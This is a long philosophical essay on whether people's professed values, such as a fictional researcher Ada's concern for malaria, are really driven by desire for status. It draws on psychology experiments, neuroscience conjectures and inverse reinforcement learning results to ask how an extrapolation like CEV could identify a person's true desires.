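These results count against treating a donation as proof of concern for the cause. But most of the giving continued when people had an easy way to avoid it, and larger gifts did not fall at all. The pressure to give is also rather different from a desire for status. Someone who gives $5 to end an awkward conversation hardly expects to be admired for it, and probably just doesn't want to disappoint the person at the door.

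The experiment is also a poor guide to the values people organise their lives around. According to the paper, it measured giving to one more charity that came to the door uninvited, and people's main donations more likely come from altruism and a desire for status. Ada's career is more like a main donation than a $5 gift at the door.

### Can people tell why they act?

Asking people about their motives would be simpler but unreliable, because people often don't know them. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and when asked directly, nearly all denied that it had mattered.

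This makes it easier to believe that Ada could be wrong about why she chose Project P, but it doesn't make status the likely explanation. The hidden cause in the experiment was the position of the stockings, not a deep desire. Confessions are also no more reliable than denials. Alexander was guessing at a cause he couldn't observe when he decided that he had crossed the street to protect his good opinion of himself.

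People also have a reason to hide a desire for status. *Be careful what you wish for* (Choi and Anderson, 2024) reports five studies with 1,811 participants. Employees gave somewhat less respect and admiration to colleagues who seemed to want status, mainly because those colleagues seemed more selfish. In the experiments, people also gave less status to someone described as wanting it than to someone whose motives they knew nothing about. People who want status therefore benefit from denying it, and Alexander's comparison with a press office suggests that sincere denial is the safest kind. But people who don't care about status will also deny wanting it, so a denial is little evidence either way.

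### Does status explain most of what people do?

Robin Hanson, whose writings inspired the two-part model, claims much more than these experiments show. In *Status Explains Lots*, he argues that status is central to bosses, schools, government, disagreement and mating. He thinks firms pay extra for tall, articulate, well-educated managers because people hate to be dominated but love to follow someone impressive. An impressive boss lets workers tell themselves that they obey out of admiration. Schools, he says, prepare children for this by having prestigious teachers give them orders and rank them.

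Some of this is plausible, but the evidence is slight. Hanson reports two Twitter polls in which respondents tended to find their teachers more impressive than their bosses, by 7 to 2 for college teachers. This result fits his account of schools, but it also fits the view that schools exist to teach and hire people who know their subjects.

His argument about disagreement has a similar gap. He says that rational people who mainly wanted accurate beliefs would not knowingly disagree, and concludes that people who do disagree must care more about something else, above all not being dominated. But they might want accurate beliefs and be bad at forming them, for instance because they overrate their own judgement.

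Much of Hanson's case also concerns a dislike of being dominated, which differs from a desire for status. A carpenter who becomes self-employed because she can't stand taking orders may not want to rank above anyone. If that dislike of taking orders is fundamental, her extrapolated values should include a desire for independence rather than for admiration.

This explanation is so broad that it is hard to test, because it can account for opposite results. It can explain workers' obedience to a boss as following prestige and their refusal as resisting dominance. Audience experiments are a stricter test because they start from a prediction that if people act for recognition, the behaviour should largely disappear without an audience. In the Princeton experiment it fell by a third, and in most studies the audience made less difference than that. Status may well play a part in very many activities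 without being most of the explanation for any of them.

Hanson could fairly reply that pressing keys for five minutes is nothing like a career. People may need little recognition to do a small favour but a great deal to spend thirty years working on malaria, and no experiment has randomly assigned scientists to work for decades with or without recognition. For commitments on that scale, the experiments support the weaker version of the objection's second premise, that social desires affect which causes people choose and how hard they work at them. Such short experiments can't show whether people would still care about those causes with no prospect of recognition.

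## How could a desire for approval produce values that no longer depend on it?

Suppose Ada would never have studied malaria if nobody had admired her for it. She could still have come to value saving lives for its own sake, just as someone who took up the piano to please a parent may come to love playing it. Whether this happens depends on how approval shapes values and on whether those values last without further approval.

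### From a friend's smile to a sense of self

In *Social drives 1* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes treats the brain as a system that learns from rewards, by which he means signals in the brain. When a hungry mouse eats cheese, the rewards are the signals that eating produces, not the cheese itself. Whatever the brain was representing just before the signal then comes to seem good as an end in itself. A person can come to want something as simple as a nap or as abstract as world peace this way.

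Byrnes calls one proposed source of these signals Approval Reward. The signal is positive when someone we like or admire feels good while thinking about or dealing with us, and negative when they feel bad. It is stronger when the other person seems more important. This would explain why thirteen-year-olds copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore forty-year-olds.

Approval Reward must also work when nobody else is there. Byrnes explains how by comparing it to the innate alarm people feel when they see a big spider. If the alarm responded only to visible spiders, people would soon learn to deal with spiders by shutting their eyes. To avoid this, the alarm must also respond to the thought of a spider nearby. Byrnes thinks that Approval Reward likewise responds to the thought of a friend's approval as well as to her smile. Someone who realises that a confusing remark an hour ago was a compliment feels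 the pleasure when she realises it, even if she is alone. The same extension would let people enjoy a good reputation among strangers online.

Imagining approval is quick and easy, so Byrnes suspects that people do it perhaps 10,000 times a day, mostly without noticing. He thinks pride is sometimes just the feeling of imagined approval. When someone he respects compliments one of his blog posts, he gets a strong urge to reread it. He eventually decided that, as he reread, he was imagining that person enjoying each paragraph.

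The last step is from pride to self-image. When people picture themselves doing something, they tend to picture how it would look to others, so the desires that their friends admire feel like their own and the rest feel like urges. For example, a woman may like both reading in bed and walking alone. If her friends admire the outdoor life, she will think of walking as what she really wants and reading as a bad habit, and the reverse if they are bookish. In Byrnes's view, this division also affects what people want to want, where they apply willpower and how they would change themselves if they could.

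That is awkward for CEV, which relies on who people want to be. When Fred disowned his hatred of Steve, he may have been applying a standard he learned from people he wanted to impress. So asking people which desires they endorse does not filter out the influence of approval, which may have shaped what they endorse.

But it doesn't follow that people with admirable values really want admiration. Byrnes imagines bringing good news to Zoe. He might be thinking that she will be happy and so will admire him more, or only that she will be happy. He believes the second description is usually right and the admiration is a by-product. He considers the difference minor because both descriptions predict nearly the same behaviour, but it matters a lot for extrapolation. If he wants admiration, Zoe's happiness has only instrumental value for him, and an AI could serve him just as well by finding an easier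 way to impress her. That wouldn't serve him as well if her happiness is a terminal value that he learned through approval.

### How much of this is conjecture?

The neuroscience is mostly conjecture. Byrnes places the source of Approval Reward in the hypothalamus and brainstem, and proposes that some neurons there mark a person as a friend while others mark a person as an enemy. As far as he knows, nobody has identified these neurons. He guesses that they are among hundreds of small, unstudied groups in the hypothalamus. He models them on hunger, where one group of neurons is active when an animal is hungry, a nearby group is active when it is full, and each suppresses the other. The comparison makes a similar arrangement for friends and enemies plausible, but it is not evidence that one exists. The theory is also still changing. In June 2026 Byrnes added a note to an older post, *Valence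 & Liking / Admiring*, telling readers not to bother with it because he had made so much progress since.

Testing the theory through behaviour would be hard too. A reader of *Social drives 1* suggested several experiments, including one on whether stage fright increases with the number of people visibly watching. Byrnes doubted that any such study would settle much, because researchers can't tell what a participant is thinking about. He added that if someone compared stage fright with how much speakers looked at the audience's eyes, he could easily explain a correlation in either direction. A theory that fits both results gains no support from either, and Hanson's claims about status had the same problem.

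The same reader objected that people often feel guilty about things they are confident nobody will discover, which looks more like a penalty for breaking a rule than a fear of disapproval. Byrnes replied that someone can be sure of getting away with something and still feel a little as though they might be caught. He compared this to sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside and feeling anxious despite knowing that the spider can't get out.

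He may be right, but there is another explanation. *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes psychological mechanisms that lead people to learn the rules around them, follow them and punish those who break them. If the motivation to follow rules is basic, people can feel guilt without a real or imagined audience, and approval may matter mainly because it shows them what the rules are.

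### Did evolution give people a single goal of status?

On Byrnes's account, approval produces many separate desires. Eli Tyre's LessWrong post, *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*, argues that evolution seems to have given many people a more unified, abstract goal, status, which survived the move to modern life. People everywhere learn what brings status locally, whether it is money, military success or scientific citations. They also plan for decades to get it, in careers that did not exist when the desire evolved. Tyre contrasts this with the usual example of evolution failing to give humans a goal. Natural selection favoured those who passed on their genes, partly by making people want sex, but contraception let them have sex without having children.

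If Tyre is right, the status objection has a clear candidate for what people really want. But Tyre says in a footnote that he may be drawing the target around where the arrow landed. A later reviewer of the post developed this doubt into an objection, arguing that genes cause people to seek various things and "human status" is a label for whatever they turned out to seek. If they had sought slightly different things, the label would have covered those. The reviewer had once learned that grooming is a mark of status among some primates, but did not start seeking to be groomed.

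This objection works better against a loose definition of status than a strict one. Someone who counts skill at video games, devotion to a band and association with a celebrity as forms of status can find status-seeking almost anywhere. Anderson and colleagues' stricter definition leaves open whether people want status.

Another commenter accepted that people plan for status but denied that this gives them a single goal. A man may work for years towards a promotion, dress carefully for a school reunion and boast about his football team without these efforts being parts of one project. People also make long-term plans to have children, and nobody concludes that their goal is to spread their genes. The commenter thought that most people have various motives loosely related to status, and that only a few, perhaps sociopaths, pursue it as a unified goal. Nobody in the discussion had defined that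 goal precisely enough to check whether people pursue it.

Tyre later called the post badly written and narrowed its point. He was arguing against a theory that evolution can only make people want things close to the senses, such as sweet tastes. Male sexual attraction fits that theory quite well, because learning that an attractive woman is infertile does not make her less attractive. The desire for status does not fit, since no list of sights and sounds would capture it, and people want prestige on internet forums where they never see one another's faces. Tyre concluded that evolution can sometimes turn an abstract concept into a long-term goal, but he did not claim that this makes AI easy to align.

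The narrower claim is much easier to defend, although Byrnes doubts that the goal is exactly status. He thinks the desire begins with the reactions of people in the room and spreads to similar situations, including online ones. It could therefore lead people to seek something other than status as they normally understand it, for instance if they became addicted to flattery from digital friends. Either way, the restated argument adds one more terminal value but doesn't show that people's other values serve it.

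### Can a motive outlive its cause?

The psychologist Gordon Allport thought that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but regularly become independent of them as a person matures. He called whatever connection remains "historical, not functional", just as a tree grows from a seed that no longer feeds it. *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (Allport, 1937) objected to theories that traced every adult interest back to a few instincts shared by everyone. In one such theory, a collector of bric-a-brac, an elderly philanthropist and a mother of several children all drew their energy from the parental instinct.

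Several of his examples concern approval. A musician masters an instrument because someone insulted his playing. Years later nobody would dare to insult his playing, and he loves the instrument more than anything else in the world. A student takes a subject to please his parents and becomes absorbed in it for life. A good workman can't bring himself to do a careless job, even when his security and other people's praise don't depend on his standards and cheaper work would earn him more.

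The psychologist William McDougall had already objected to an earlier version of this idea. If practice could turn a means into an end, he argued, people would become more and more driven to walk and get dressed, which they practise every day. Allport answered that a skill drives people only while it is incomplete. Children walk for its own sake while they are learning, but adults who can already walk well do it to get somewhere. Science, art and love are never complete, so they can motivate people for a lifetime. This is a good answer for the mathematician in Dai's two-part model, who will not run out of theorems. It is less convincing for honesty or kindness, which don't seem to be tasks that people are trying to finish.

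*Thou Art Godshatter*, a 2007 essay by Yudkowsky, describes a similar separation between desires and their cause in human evolution. It points out that before the twentieth century, nobody had an explicit concept of inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how well someone's genes spread through their own children and their relatives' children. People have no instinctive horror of condoms, and sex is pleasant whether or not it could lead to a child. Natural selection gave people many separate desires, including tastes for novelty, elegance and challenge. Each may have helped human ancestors reproduce, but none is a desire to reproduce as much as possible.

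Shard theory is a comparable claim about learning within a single life. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed the theory, which the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner was a researcher, summarised in *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022). A shard is an influence on decisions that is active in certain contexts. For example, when a person sees a friend smile, the brain's reward centre activates, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. Enough repetition builds a "friendship shard". Ada could have acquired one shard for helping her patients and another for winning applause in the same way. The first might dominate when she visits a clinic and the second when she chooses where to publish, and neither would be a means to the other.

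Evolution, however, can't revise anyone's desires during their lifetime, whereas a person who learned a value through approval usually still wants approval, which could keep changing that value. Byrnes holds that a learned desire lasts only as long as rewards keep supporting it. Someone whose favourite activity has become completely miserable and embarrassing may try it once more, but probably not ten times.

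This seems to contradict Allport, but the two views are compatible if another motive replaces approval. Byrnes thinks people have dozens of innate drives, and the musician's love of his instrument could survive on the pleasure of playing. Approval would then explain only how that love began. Alternatively, the musician could be imagining an audience, perhaps a teacher who died long ago. His love of music would then survive without praise from anyone alive, but it would still depend on Approval Reward.

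Even this kind of dependence does not make music a means to approval. A mother's love for her baby may depend on her hormones, but she doesn't love the baby in order to have the hormones. Whatever sustains a desire, like whatever first caused it, can differ from what the desire is for. If the musician would happily give up music for any hobby that his teacher would have admired as much, he wants the imagined praise; otherwise, he wants to play.

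### Learning what to want from other people

The clearest evidence that a means can become an end comes from rats. *Cultural Incentive Learning* (Rigoli and Lennon, 2025) describes an experiment in which rats repeatedly saw a visual cue just before they received sugar water. Researchers then made the sugar water unappealing by giving it to the rats with a chemical that made them ill. When the rats were later given a lever that produced only the cue, they pressed it repeatedly. They could hardly have been using the cue to get a drink they no longer wanted. According to Rigoli and Lennon, the cue had become valuable in itself.

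Rigoli and Lennon suggest that brains treat reliable signs of food or safety as valuable because this takes less effort than working out how each sign leads to them. The disadvantage is that a sign keeps its value for a while after it stops leading to anything. If praise or punishment can have the same effect as sugar water, people will acquire values that outlast the praise or punishment. Their hypothetical example is a medieval French serf who obeys his lord to avoid punishment and comes to value obedience itself.

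People can also learn what to value by watching others. In one study, children aged three to five did no better at a task when a correct answer earned them a plastic disc. After they watched other children receive discs, the discs did improve their performance. Rigoli and Lennon infer that the children thought their peers wanted the discs and began to want them too. The children might instead have assumed the discs were useful for something, but even then they had learned what to pursue without anyone's praise.

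The objection overlooks how another person's status can shape our values. People are more likely to imitate someone who is similar to them, skilled or of high status, and Rigoli and Lennon conjecture that the same traits make people more likely to adopt someone's goals. Ada might have picked up her concern about malaria from a famous supervisor. The supervisor's status would then explain why Ada cares about malaria, even if Ada never wanted status herself.

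Rigoli and Lennon do not assume that this always happens. Someone who copies a prestigious person's haircut may have come to like the haircut, or may think it will make other people like them. They consider it unknown when such imitation creates new ends and when it only supplies new means to existing ones. So the psychology shows that approval and prestige could produce values that people hold for their own sake, but not how many of the values people profess arose this way.

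### What would show that a value has persisted?

The rat experiment suggests testing whether a person still pursues a value after losing either the reward it used to bring or the desire for that reward. Ada, for example, might never receive any credit for her work, or might stop caring what her field thinks of her. In the first case, she would have to know that recognition was not coming, since otherwise she might keep working in the hope of it. The change would also have to last long enough for a desire that still depended on approval to fade, which could take years in a career.

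Persistence alone is not enough to show that someone has a value, because habits persist too. Allport's evidence includes stammers, phobias and rats that still scratched their ears a month after researchers had irritated the skin there, when no trace of the irritation remained. He also describes rats that were trained on a long, difficult path to a goal and kept using it for a time after learning a short, easy one. Someone who wanted the goal, and wasn't just following a habit, would take the short path. So if Ada wants to save lives, she should be willing to change her methods, or leave malaria research, when she finds a better way to save them.

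People can still imagine being approved of after they lose real approval, so the most informative cases are those in which a person expects even the people they admire to disapprove. Allport describes one. A young mother looks after an unwanted child partly because she fears what the neighbours will say. Years later the child is a criminal, the neighbours criticise her for indulging him and she feels no pride in him, yet she stands by him. She has lost the approval that first kept her caring for him, and has little reason to imagine anyone admiring her now. Allport offers her as a familiar type, not a documented case, but a real case like hers would be strong evidence that a value no longer depends on approval.

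If a value fades when approval disappears, the conclusion is less clear. Ada might have been using her patients as a means to recognition all along, or she might have cared about them for their own sake and slowly stopped. Telling which is true requires knowing how she would have responded at the start if offered the same recognition for work that saved nobody. If she would have accepted without regret, recognition was what she wanted. If she would have refused, or accepted with a sense of loss, then saving lives was one of her ends, even if she needed approval to keep caring about it.

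## Can behaviour or brain data show which desire is the real one?

Whether Ada ever cared about her patients for their own sake depends partly on how she would have responded to offers she never received. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that even an observer who knew how she would respond in every possible situation could not tell what she wants without also assuming something about how she reasons.

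### Why any goal fits any behaviour

Their result concerns inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for working out an agent's goals from its behaviour. A reward function scores each action in each situation by how much the person wants it. A policy describes what the person would do in every situation, including those that never arise. The planner, which includes all of the person's reasoning skills and biases, turns a reward function into a policy. At best, an observer knows the policy and has to infer the reward function and the planner from it.

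Any reward function can fit any policy when combined with a suitable planner. Similarly, knowing that two numbers add up to ten doesn't tell you what either number is, because for any first number there is a second that makes up the difference. More observations wouldn't help, since Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the whole policy.

When many explanations fit the same data, people usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. By this measure, some absurd explanations are very simple, such as that the person wants nothing and just happens to act this way, or that they want to do exactly what they do at every moment. Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce how the person acts in each situation, and these two add very little to that information.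 A sensible explanation has to add a lot, such as how far an irrelevant number raises the price someone will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect on what they will pay for wine.

Every sensible explanation also has an opposite that fits the behaviour equally well. The sensible explanation combines a planner p with a reward function R to give the policy p(R). The opposite one reverses the sign of every reward and replaces p with a planner that treats good as bad and bad as good. The two reversals cancel out, so the behaviour is exactly the same. The second program is hardly any longer than the first, so simplicity can't distinguish a person from someone with the opposite desires who gets everything backwards.

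The claim that sensible explanations are longer than absurd ones is a conjecture, though the examples make it plausible. The argument about twins doesn't depend on it. Both arguments assume a reasonable programming language, because someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character long.

People still judge what others want all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these "normative assumptions" and argue that people can't have learned them from observation alone.

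### Three readings of Ada's choice

Ada chose Project P, which would save fewer lives than Project Q but bring her more recognition. An observer who knows only this can't tell whether she read the estimates correctly, and could explain her choice in at least three ways. Extrapolation should keep her goal and correct her errors, so its result depends on which explanation is right.

| Reading | Score for P | Score for Q | Why she picks P | Choice after correction |
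|---|---|---|---|---|
| She wants recognition and reasons well | 9 | 2 | It has the higher score | P |
| She wants to save lives but thinks P saves 120 | 120 | 100 | It has the higher score | Q, because P really saves 60 |
| She wants to avoid recognition but reasons backwards | −9 | −2 | It has the lower score | Q |

Ada's behaviour can't rule out the backwards reading, because the backwards and recognition readings make the same predictions about everything she will ever do. If she gives interviews, she may enjoy attention, or she may want to avoid it and be choosing actions that bring more of it. Her saying that she loves applause wouldn't help, because speaking is behaviour too. We reject the backwards reading because we assume that people are not reliably terrible at getting what they want, which is a very safe assumption but not one that her behaviour can prove.

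Evidence can do more to separate the recognition reading from the one in which Ada is mistaken. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, describes a similar case in which Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf, either because he wants anchovies or because he wants tuna and thinks the can contains it. If an AI already has information that Ben hates anchovies, that is a reason to suspect a mistake. Likewise, if Ada's notes gave the figure for P as 120, that would support the reading in which she is mistaken.

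De Font-Reaulx also points out that a ranking of what someone prefers leaves out why they prefer it. Miriam gets a flu vaccine because she doesn't want flu. An AI that recorded only that she likes being vaccinated could not infer that she values being free of flu. Similarly, a record that Ada prefers P to Q doesn't distinguish her terminal values from her instrumental ones.

### Would Ada choose P if nobody knew?

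One test is to ask Ada whether she would choose P if nobody ever learned who did the work. If she wants only recognition, she should have no preference, because neither project would bring her any. If she thinks P saves 120 people, she should still choose it. If she switches to Q, she probably cares about both lives and recognition, a possibility that the table leaves out.

But Ada might not know the answer. *On Unconscious Influences (Part 1)* (2017) compares the conscious mind to a blind man with a guide dog. The dog's pull affects where he goes, but he can't tell how much of that pull is due to the traffic light and how much to oncoming cars, so he can't say what he would do if one of them changed. If Ada's desire for recognition is unconscious, she may sincerely but wrongly predict that she would choose P anyway.

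The essay proposes another test that relies less on self-knowledge. Suppose an employer unconsciously prefers men but consciously wants to treat the sexes equally. The employer will be indifferent between two CVs that differ only in the applicant's sex. But if the man and the woman also have different degrees, such as a PhD and an MBA, the employer will favour the man whichever degree he has. Researchers could similarly offer Ada two projects that would each save 100 lives, one in Ghana and one in Kenya, and vary which one would make her famous. If she denied caring about fame when it was the only difference between two projects, but chose whichever country's project would make her famous, fame would be influencing her without her knowledge.

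*On Unconscious Influences (Part 1)* treats inconsistencies like these as better evidence than sweating, reaction times or people's faulty explanations of their own behaviour. Someone who explains a choice badly may just be inarticulate. The essay also warns that many experiments in the tradition of Nisbett and Wilson have been hard to replicate or are open to other interpretations.

But finding a hidden influence on someone's choices doesn't show that it is what they really want. Most people would call the employer's preference for men a bias and want to correct it. Someone making the status objection would call Ada's preference for fame, revealed by the same kind of test, her true desire. The evidence has the same form in both cases, so something else must justify treating them differently.

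### Potato chips and the far-sighted self

Some models assume that a person contains two decision-makers. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) begins with a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. A host who concludes that the guest loves chips will refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping the host will take it away.

Their model applies this to online platforms. An impulsive "system 1" and a far-sighted "system 2" share control of each user. If a post appeals to system 1, the user automatically goes on to the next one. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to stay. Let p be the probability that a post appeals to system 1, and q the probability after each post that system 2 still wants more. On average the user wants to see 1/(1 − q) posts, but sees 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p).

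If q is 0.9, for example, the user wants ten posts. She sees ten if p is zero, but fourteen if p is 0.8. A platform that measured only how many posts she saw would count this as a 40% improvement. But if each post she wants is worth twice as much to system 2 as whatever else she could be doing, and the extra posts are worth nothing, her net benefit from the visit falls by 40%.

Platforms could detect the problem by asking users how satisfied they are after long and short visits, or how long they had meant to stay. The answers could reveal a conflict between the two systems but wouldn't show which one is right. Kleinberg and colleagues treat system 2's preferences as the person's "actual" ones, but acknowledge that one could instead say the person has two inconsistent sets of preferences.

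Their assumption is easy to accept for potato chips. It is much less useful against the status objection, because people may plan for decades to win recognition. In Dai's two-part model, the status-seeking part is the one that plans ahead, so a rule that always favoured the far-sighted part could favour status.

### What could a brain scan add?

Looking inside an agent can sometimes show which goal led to a choice when the choice alone does not. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which only four tens would beat, and she calls even though Bob has been playing very confidently. She may want to win money and be going by the odds, which favour her. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the tens.

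If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above half. The other would estimate it from Bob's manner and call if it was below half. But this works only if we know what the parts of the program represent, and nothing in a brain marks what each neuron represents.

Researchers have to work out what brain activity means by comparing it with people's situations, behaviour and reports, as Tomova's team did with craving. If a region of Ada's brain became more active whenever she thought about P, she might be hoping for applause, expecting to save more people or dreading the attention. Further scans could narrow this down. If the region also responded to patients recovering but never to praise, that would be evidence that she wasn't hoping for applause. Even if scans showed what drove her choice, they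 wouldn't settle whether to treat it as a goal or as a bias.

### What do newer methods assume?

Methods that infer goals from behaviour can work very well when their assumptions are roughly true. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey methods from economics and machine learning that assume people maximise expected reward. In the largest published application they know of, researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer what travellers want from a route, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. Most travellers are fairly good at choosing routes, so the assumption probably causes little error.

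But a good fit doesn't prove the assumption is true. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that a standard model of noisy but rational choice can fit any behaviour in which every option has some chance of being chosen, so the goals it infers may not be the person's own. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) instead trains a system on examples of behaviour paired with the goals behind it, so the system can learn from people who make any kind of mistake. To use this method on Ada, someone would first have to know the true goals of many people like her.

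Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) make their assumption unusually explicit in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*. The observer specifies a limit on how far each person's behaviour could fall short of the best possible. The method then rules out any goal under which someone would have exceeded their limit. If people's behaviour varies enough, this can recover the right goals even when nobody acts close to optimally.

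Suppose an observer applied this method to Ada, whose choice of P would mean 40 fewer lives saved. The method would rule out saving lives as her goal if the observer assumed that she never falls short by more than 30 lives, but not if the observer allowed for 50. The answer depends on the limit, which the observer can't learn from her behaviour.

Extrapolation is also meant to improve on a person's judgement, but goals learned from behaviour may not do that. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) reports that when an expert's behaviour departs from what the method assumes, the learned goals transfer to new settings only about as well as the expert performs.

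### What counts as a mistake?

Suppose Ada would choose P on an ordinary day, Q after a week on a malaria ward, and P again after a rival won a prize. Even a complete record of her behaviour wouldn't show whether the week on the ward improved her judgement or overwhelmed her. It also wouldn't show whether envy distorted her judgement or reminded her of something she wanted.

Factual errors are the easiest to identify, because we can check how many lives P would save without knowing Ada's goals. But we need to know her goals to tell whether an error mattered. If she cares only about recognition, her mistaken belief that P would save 120 people didn't matter.

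People can also act against what attracts them without making any mistake. Fanciullo's *On Sense and Preference* gives the example of Jill, who would love wine with dinner but drinks water because she promised her husband she would stay sober. She prefers wine in the sense that it attracts her, and water in the sense that, with her promise in mind, she is more disposed to choose it. Her choice shows only the second kind of preference, and correcting her beliefs or reasoning would not turn one kind into the other.

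*The Specification Trap* (2025) connects the problem to David Hume's point that facts alone can't establish what ought to be, so no amount of data about what people choose can settle what they ought to choose. That is right, but whether Ada wants both to be recognised and to save lives may be a question of psychological fact, even if her behaviour doesn't reveal the answer. If she has both desires, psychology is less likely to tell us which is "real".

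### Why trust a hypothetical over a whole life?

One argument against CEV is meant to hold even if we had a perfect brain scanner. We can already learn what people value by offering them trade-offs and asking them questions. The scanner would explain how their brains produce those values, but the only new information relevant to CEV would be how they would behave in unfamiliar situations. Suppose a man has sincerely defended some value all his life, and the scanner shows that he would care about it less in some unusual situation. Why should that situation reveal his true values better than his whole life does? There are probably other situations where he would care about it more.

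This argument counts at least as strongly against the status objection. Someone might say that Ada really wants status because she would abandon malaria research if another field offered her more fame. That reasoning also treats a hypothetical choice as better evidence of what she wants than her life's work.

Defenders of CEV can reply with the diamond example. Fred might ask for box A every day of his life if nobody ever opened it. What he would choose after seeing inside is still better evidence of what he wants than all those requests. This reply is convincing for instrumental values, and the critic who proposed the scanner argument accepted it. But people often don't know which of their values are instrumental, so the reply doesn't show whether Ada values malaria research for its own sake or as a means to something else.

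Another reply is that an outside process may serve people's values more reliably than their own judgement. For example, travellers about to leave on a thirty-year space voyage could choose all their food immediately, without time for research, or leave the choice to an expert who had analysed their bodies' needs. Most would do better with the expert. The critic agreed about food, but answered that good nutrition is fairly objective (an expert can check whether the travellers are getting scurvy), while many choices about values are not.

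A stronger reason to trust some hypotheticals is that ordinary life may not separate a person's possible goals. If all of Ada's past successes both saved lives and won praise, they fit either goal. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove a related result about agents that competently pursue a known goal. In one example, a medical AI has learned exactly how two treatments affect its patients, and observers want to know which it would choose for patients when a second drug holds their blood pressure constant. Two models of the disease fit all their observations but favour opposite treatments. An unfamiliar situation can therefore provide information that a long record of familiar ones does not.

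But an unfamiliar situation doesn't necessarily reveal someone's true values. Torture would also make Ada behave in ways she never had before, and nobody would say it brought out her true values. Torture changes Ada herself, whereas offering her an anonymous project mainly changes her options. CEV includes hypotheticals of both kinds. Telling Ada how many lives each project saves mostly gives her information, but making her more the person she wishes she were changes her, perhaps a great deal. CEV's defenders need a reason to think this change would bring out her values rather than replace them, and a scan of her present brain can't provide one.

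## Which desires should count as a person's own?

Suppose a brain scan proved that Ada wants both to save lives and to win recognition. An AI acting for her would still need a rule for deciding which desires count as hers. The rule might favour the desires she is conscious of, the ones she approves of, or the ones she would keep if she knew all the facts. It might also exclude desires with a disreputable origin. Some theorists doubt that she has a true preference for any rule to find.

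### Does the conscious mind come first?

A man has lost his wife and children because of his drinking. He says he wants to stop, but he keeps drinking. The economist Bryan Caplan suspects that such a man may prefer alcohol to his family, and say otherwise because people pity a drunk who repents. Alexander objects in *Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?* (2009) that people also fight their bad habits in secret. He tried techniques against procrastination without telling anyone, and dieters who eat cupcakes alone still feel guilty.

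A cynic could accept that the man is sincere and say that he has fooled himself to fool others. Alexander argues that this cynic would then agree with a more charitable observer about the facts. Both think that the conscious mind controls what the man says and the unconscious mind controls what he does. They disagree only about which mind's preferences to call his real ones.

Alexander sides with the conscious mind because it can reason, take account of morality and have experiences. In the comments, Hanson objected that this assumed the answer. He asked why the unconscious mind couldn't do these things too, and why they are the things that matter. Alexander replied that the unconscious mind has no experiences by definition, so it deserves no more moral concern than a rock. He also considers it irrational. His unconscious mind makes him flee haunted houses although he knows there are no ghosts,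 and it cares more about a photogenic American than a starving Ethiopian. He has obsessive-compulsive disorder, and his other unconscious urges seem to him more like an urge to shut a door eighty-two times than like anything worth respecting.

Hanson answered that this was only the conscious mind's opinion of itself. Alexander rightly pointed out that one could dismiss any argument that way, including the case for evolution. But his examples of irrationality prove less than he thinks, because someone can be bad at pursuing an aim that still matters, as Fred was when he asked for the wrong box. The argument from experience is stronger, because it is hard to see who benefits when an AI satisfies a desire that nobody feels.

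But putting the conscious mind first would not remove the social desires, because most people know they want friends and many know they want respect. Alexander also cares about how the unconscious mind affects conscious feelings. So if Ada chose Project Q and then felt wretched for ten years without knowing why, her misery would count even if the hidden desire behind it did not.

Another argument for the conscious mind is that unconscious urges may not be preferences at all. A woman on a diet may badly want the cookie in front of her. But if no cookie were in sight, she would not be tempted to press a button that put one in her stomach, and she would gladly press a button that removed her urge for cookies. A boy who dreams of being an astronaut, by contrast, would press a button that made him one and refuse to press a button that took away the dream.

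The desire for status looks more like the boy's dream in one respect, since people pursue it for decades and in new ways. But heroin addicts can also spend decades finding new ways to get the drug, and they might still be glad to lose the craving. So a person can plan for something without wanting to go on wanting it. Many people would be horrified by a button that removed their desire for friends. Fewer would mind one that removed their desire to outrank their colleagues, and some would pay to press it.

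### Could the two sides compromise?

Hanson thinks people care less about their ideals than they suppose. In *Toward Honest Ideals*, he observes that people follow their ideals more closely when doing so requires little sacrifice, when others can see and remember it, and when the onlookers are numerous or important. He cites research in which romantic motives made women more helpful in public but not in private. This regular pattern looks to him more like a detailed plan to balance a good image against the sacrifices it requires than like weakness of will. If a company protected the environment only when the publicity was worth the expense, we would call its ideals public relations, even if its spokespeople believed in them.

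The comparison is more useful for predicting what people will do than for deciding which of their wishes to serve, because a company's spokesperson is one employee among many, while a person's conscious mind is the part that feels hope and disappointment. In a related reply to Hanson's earlier post *Resolving Your Hypocrisy* (2006), Yudkowsky accepted that he might be wrong about the causes of his actions, but he said this didn't change his ideals and only meant that he had to enforce them.

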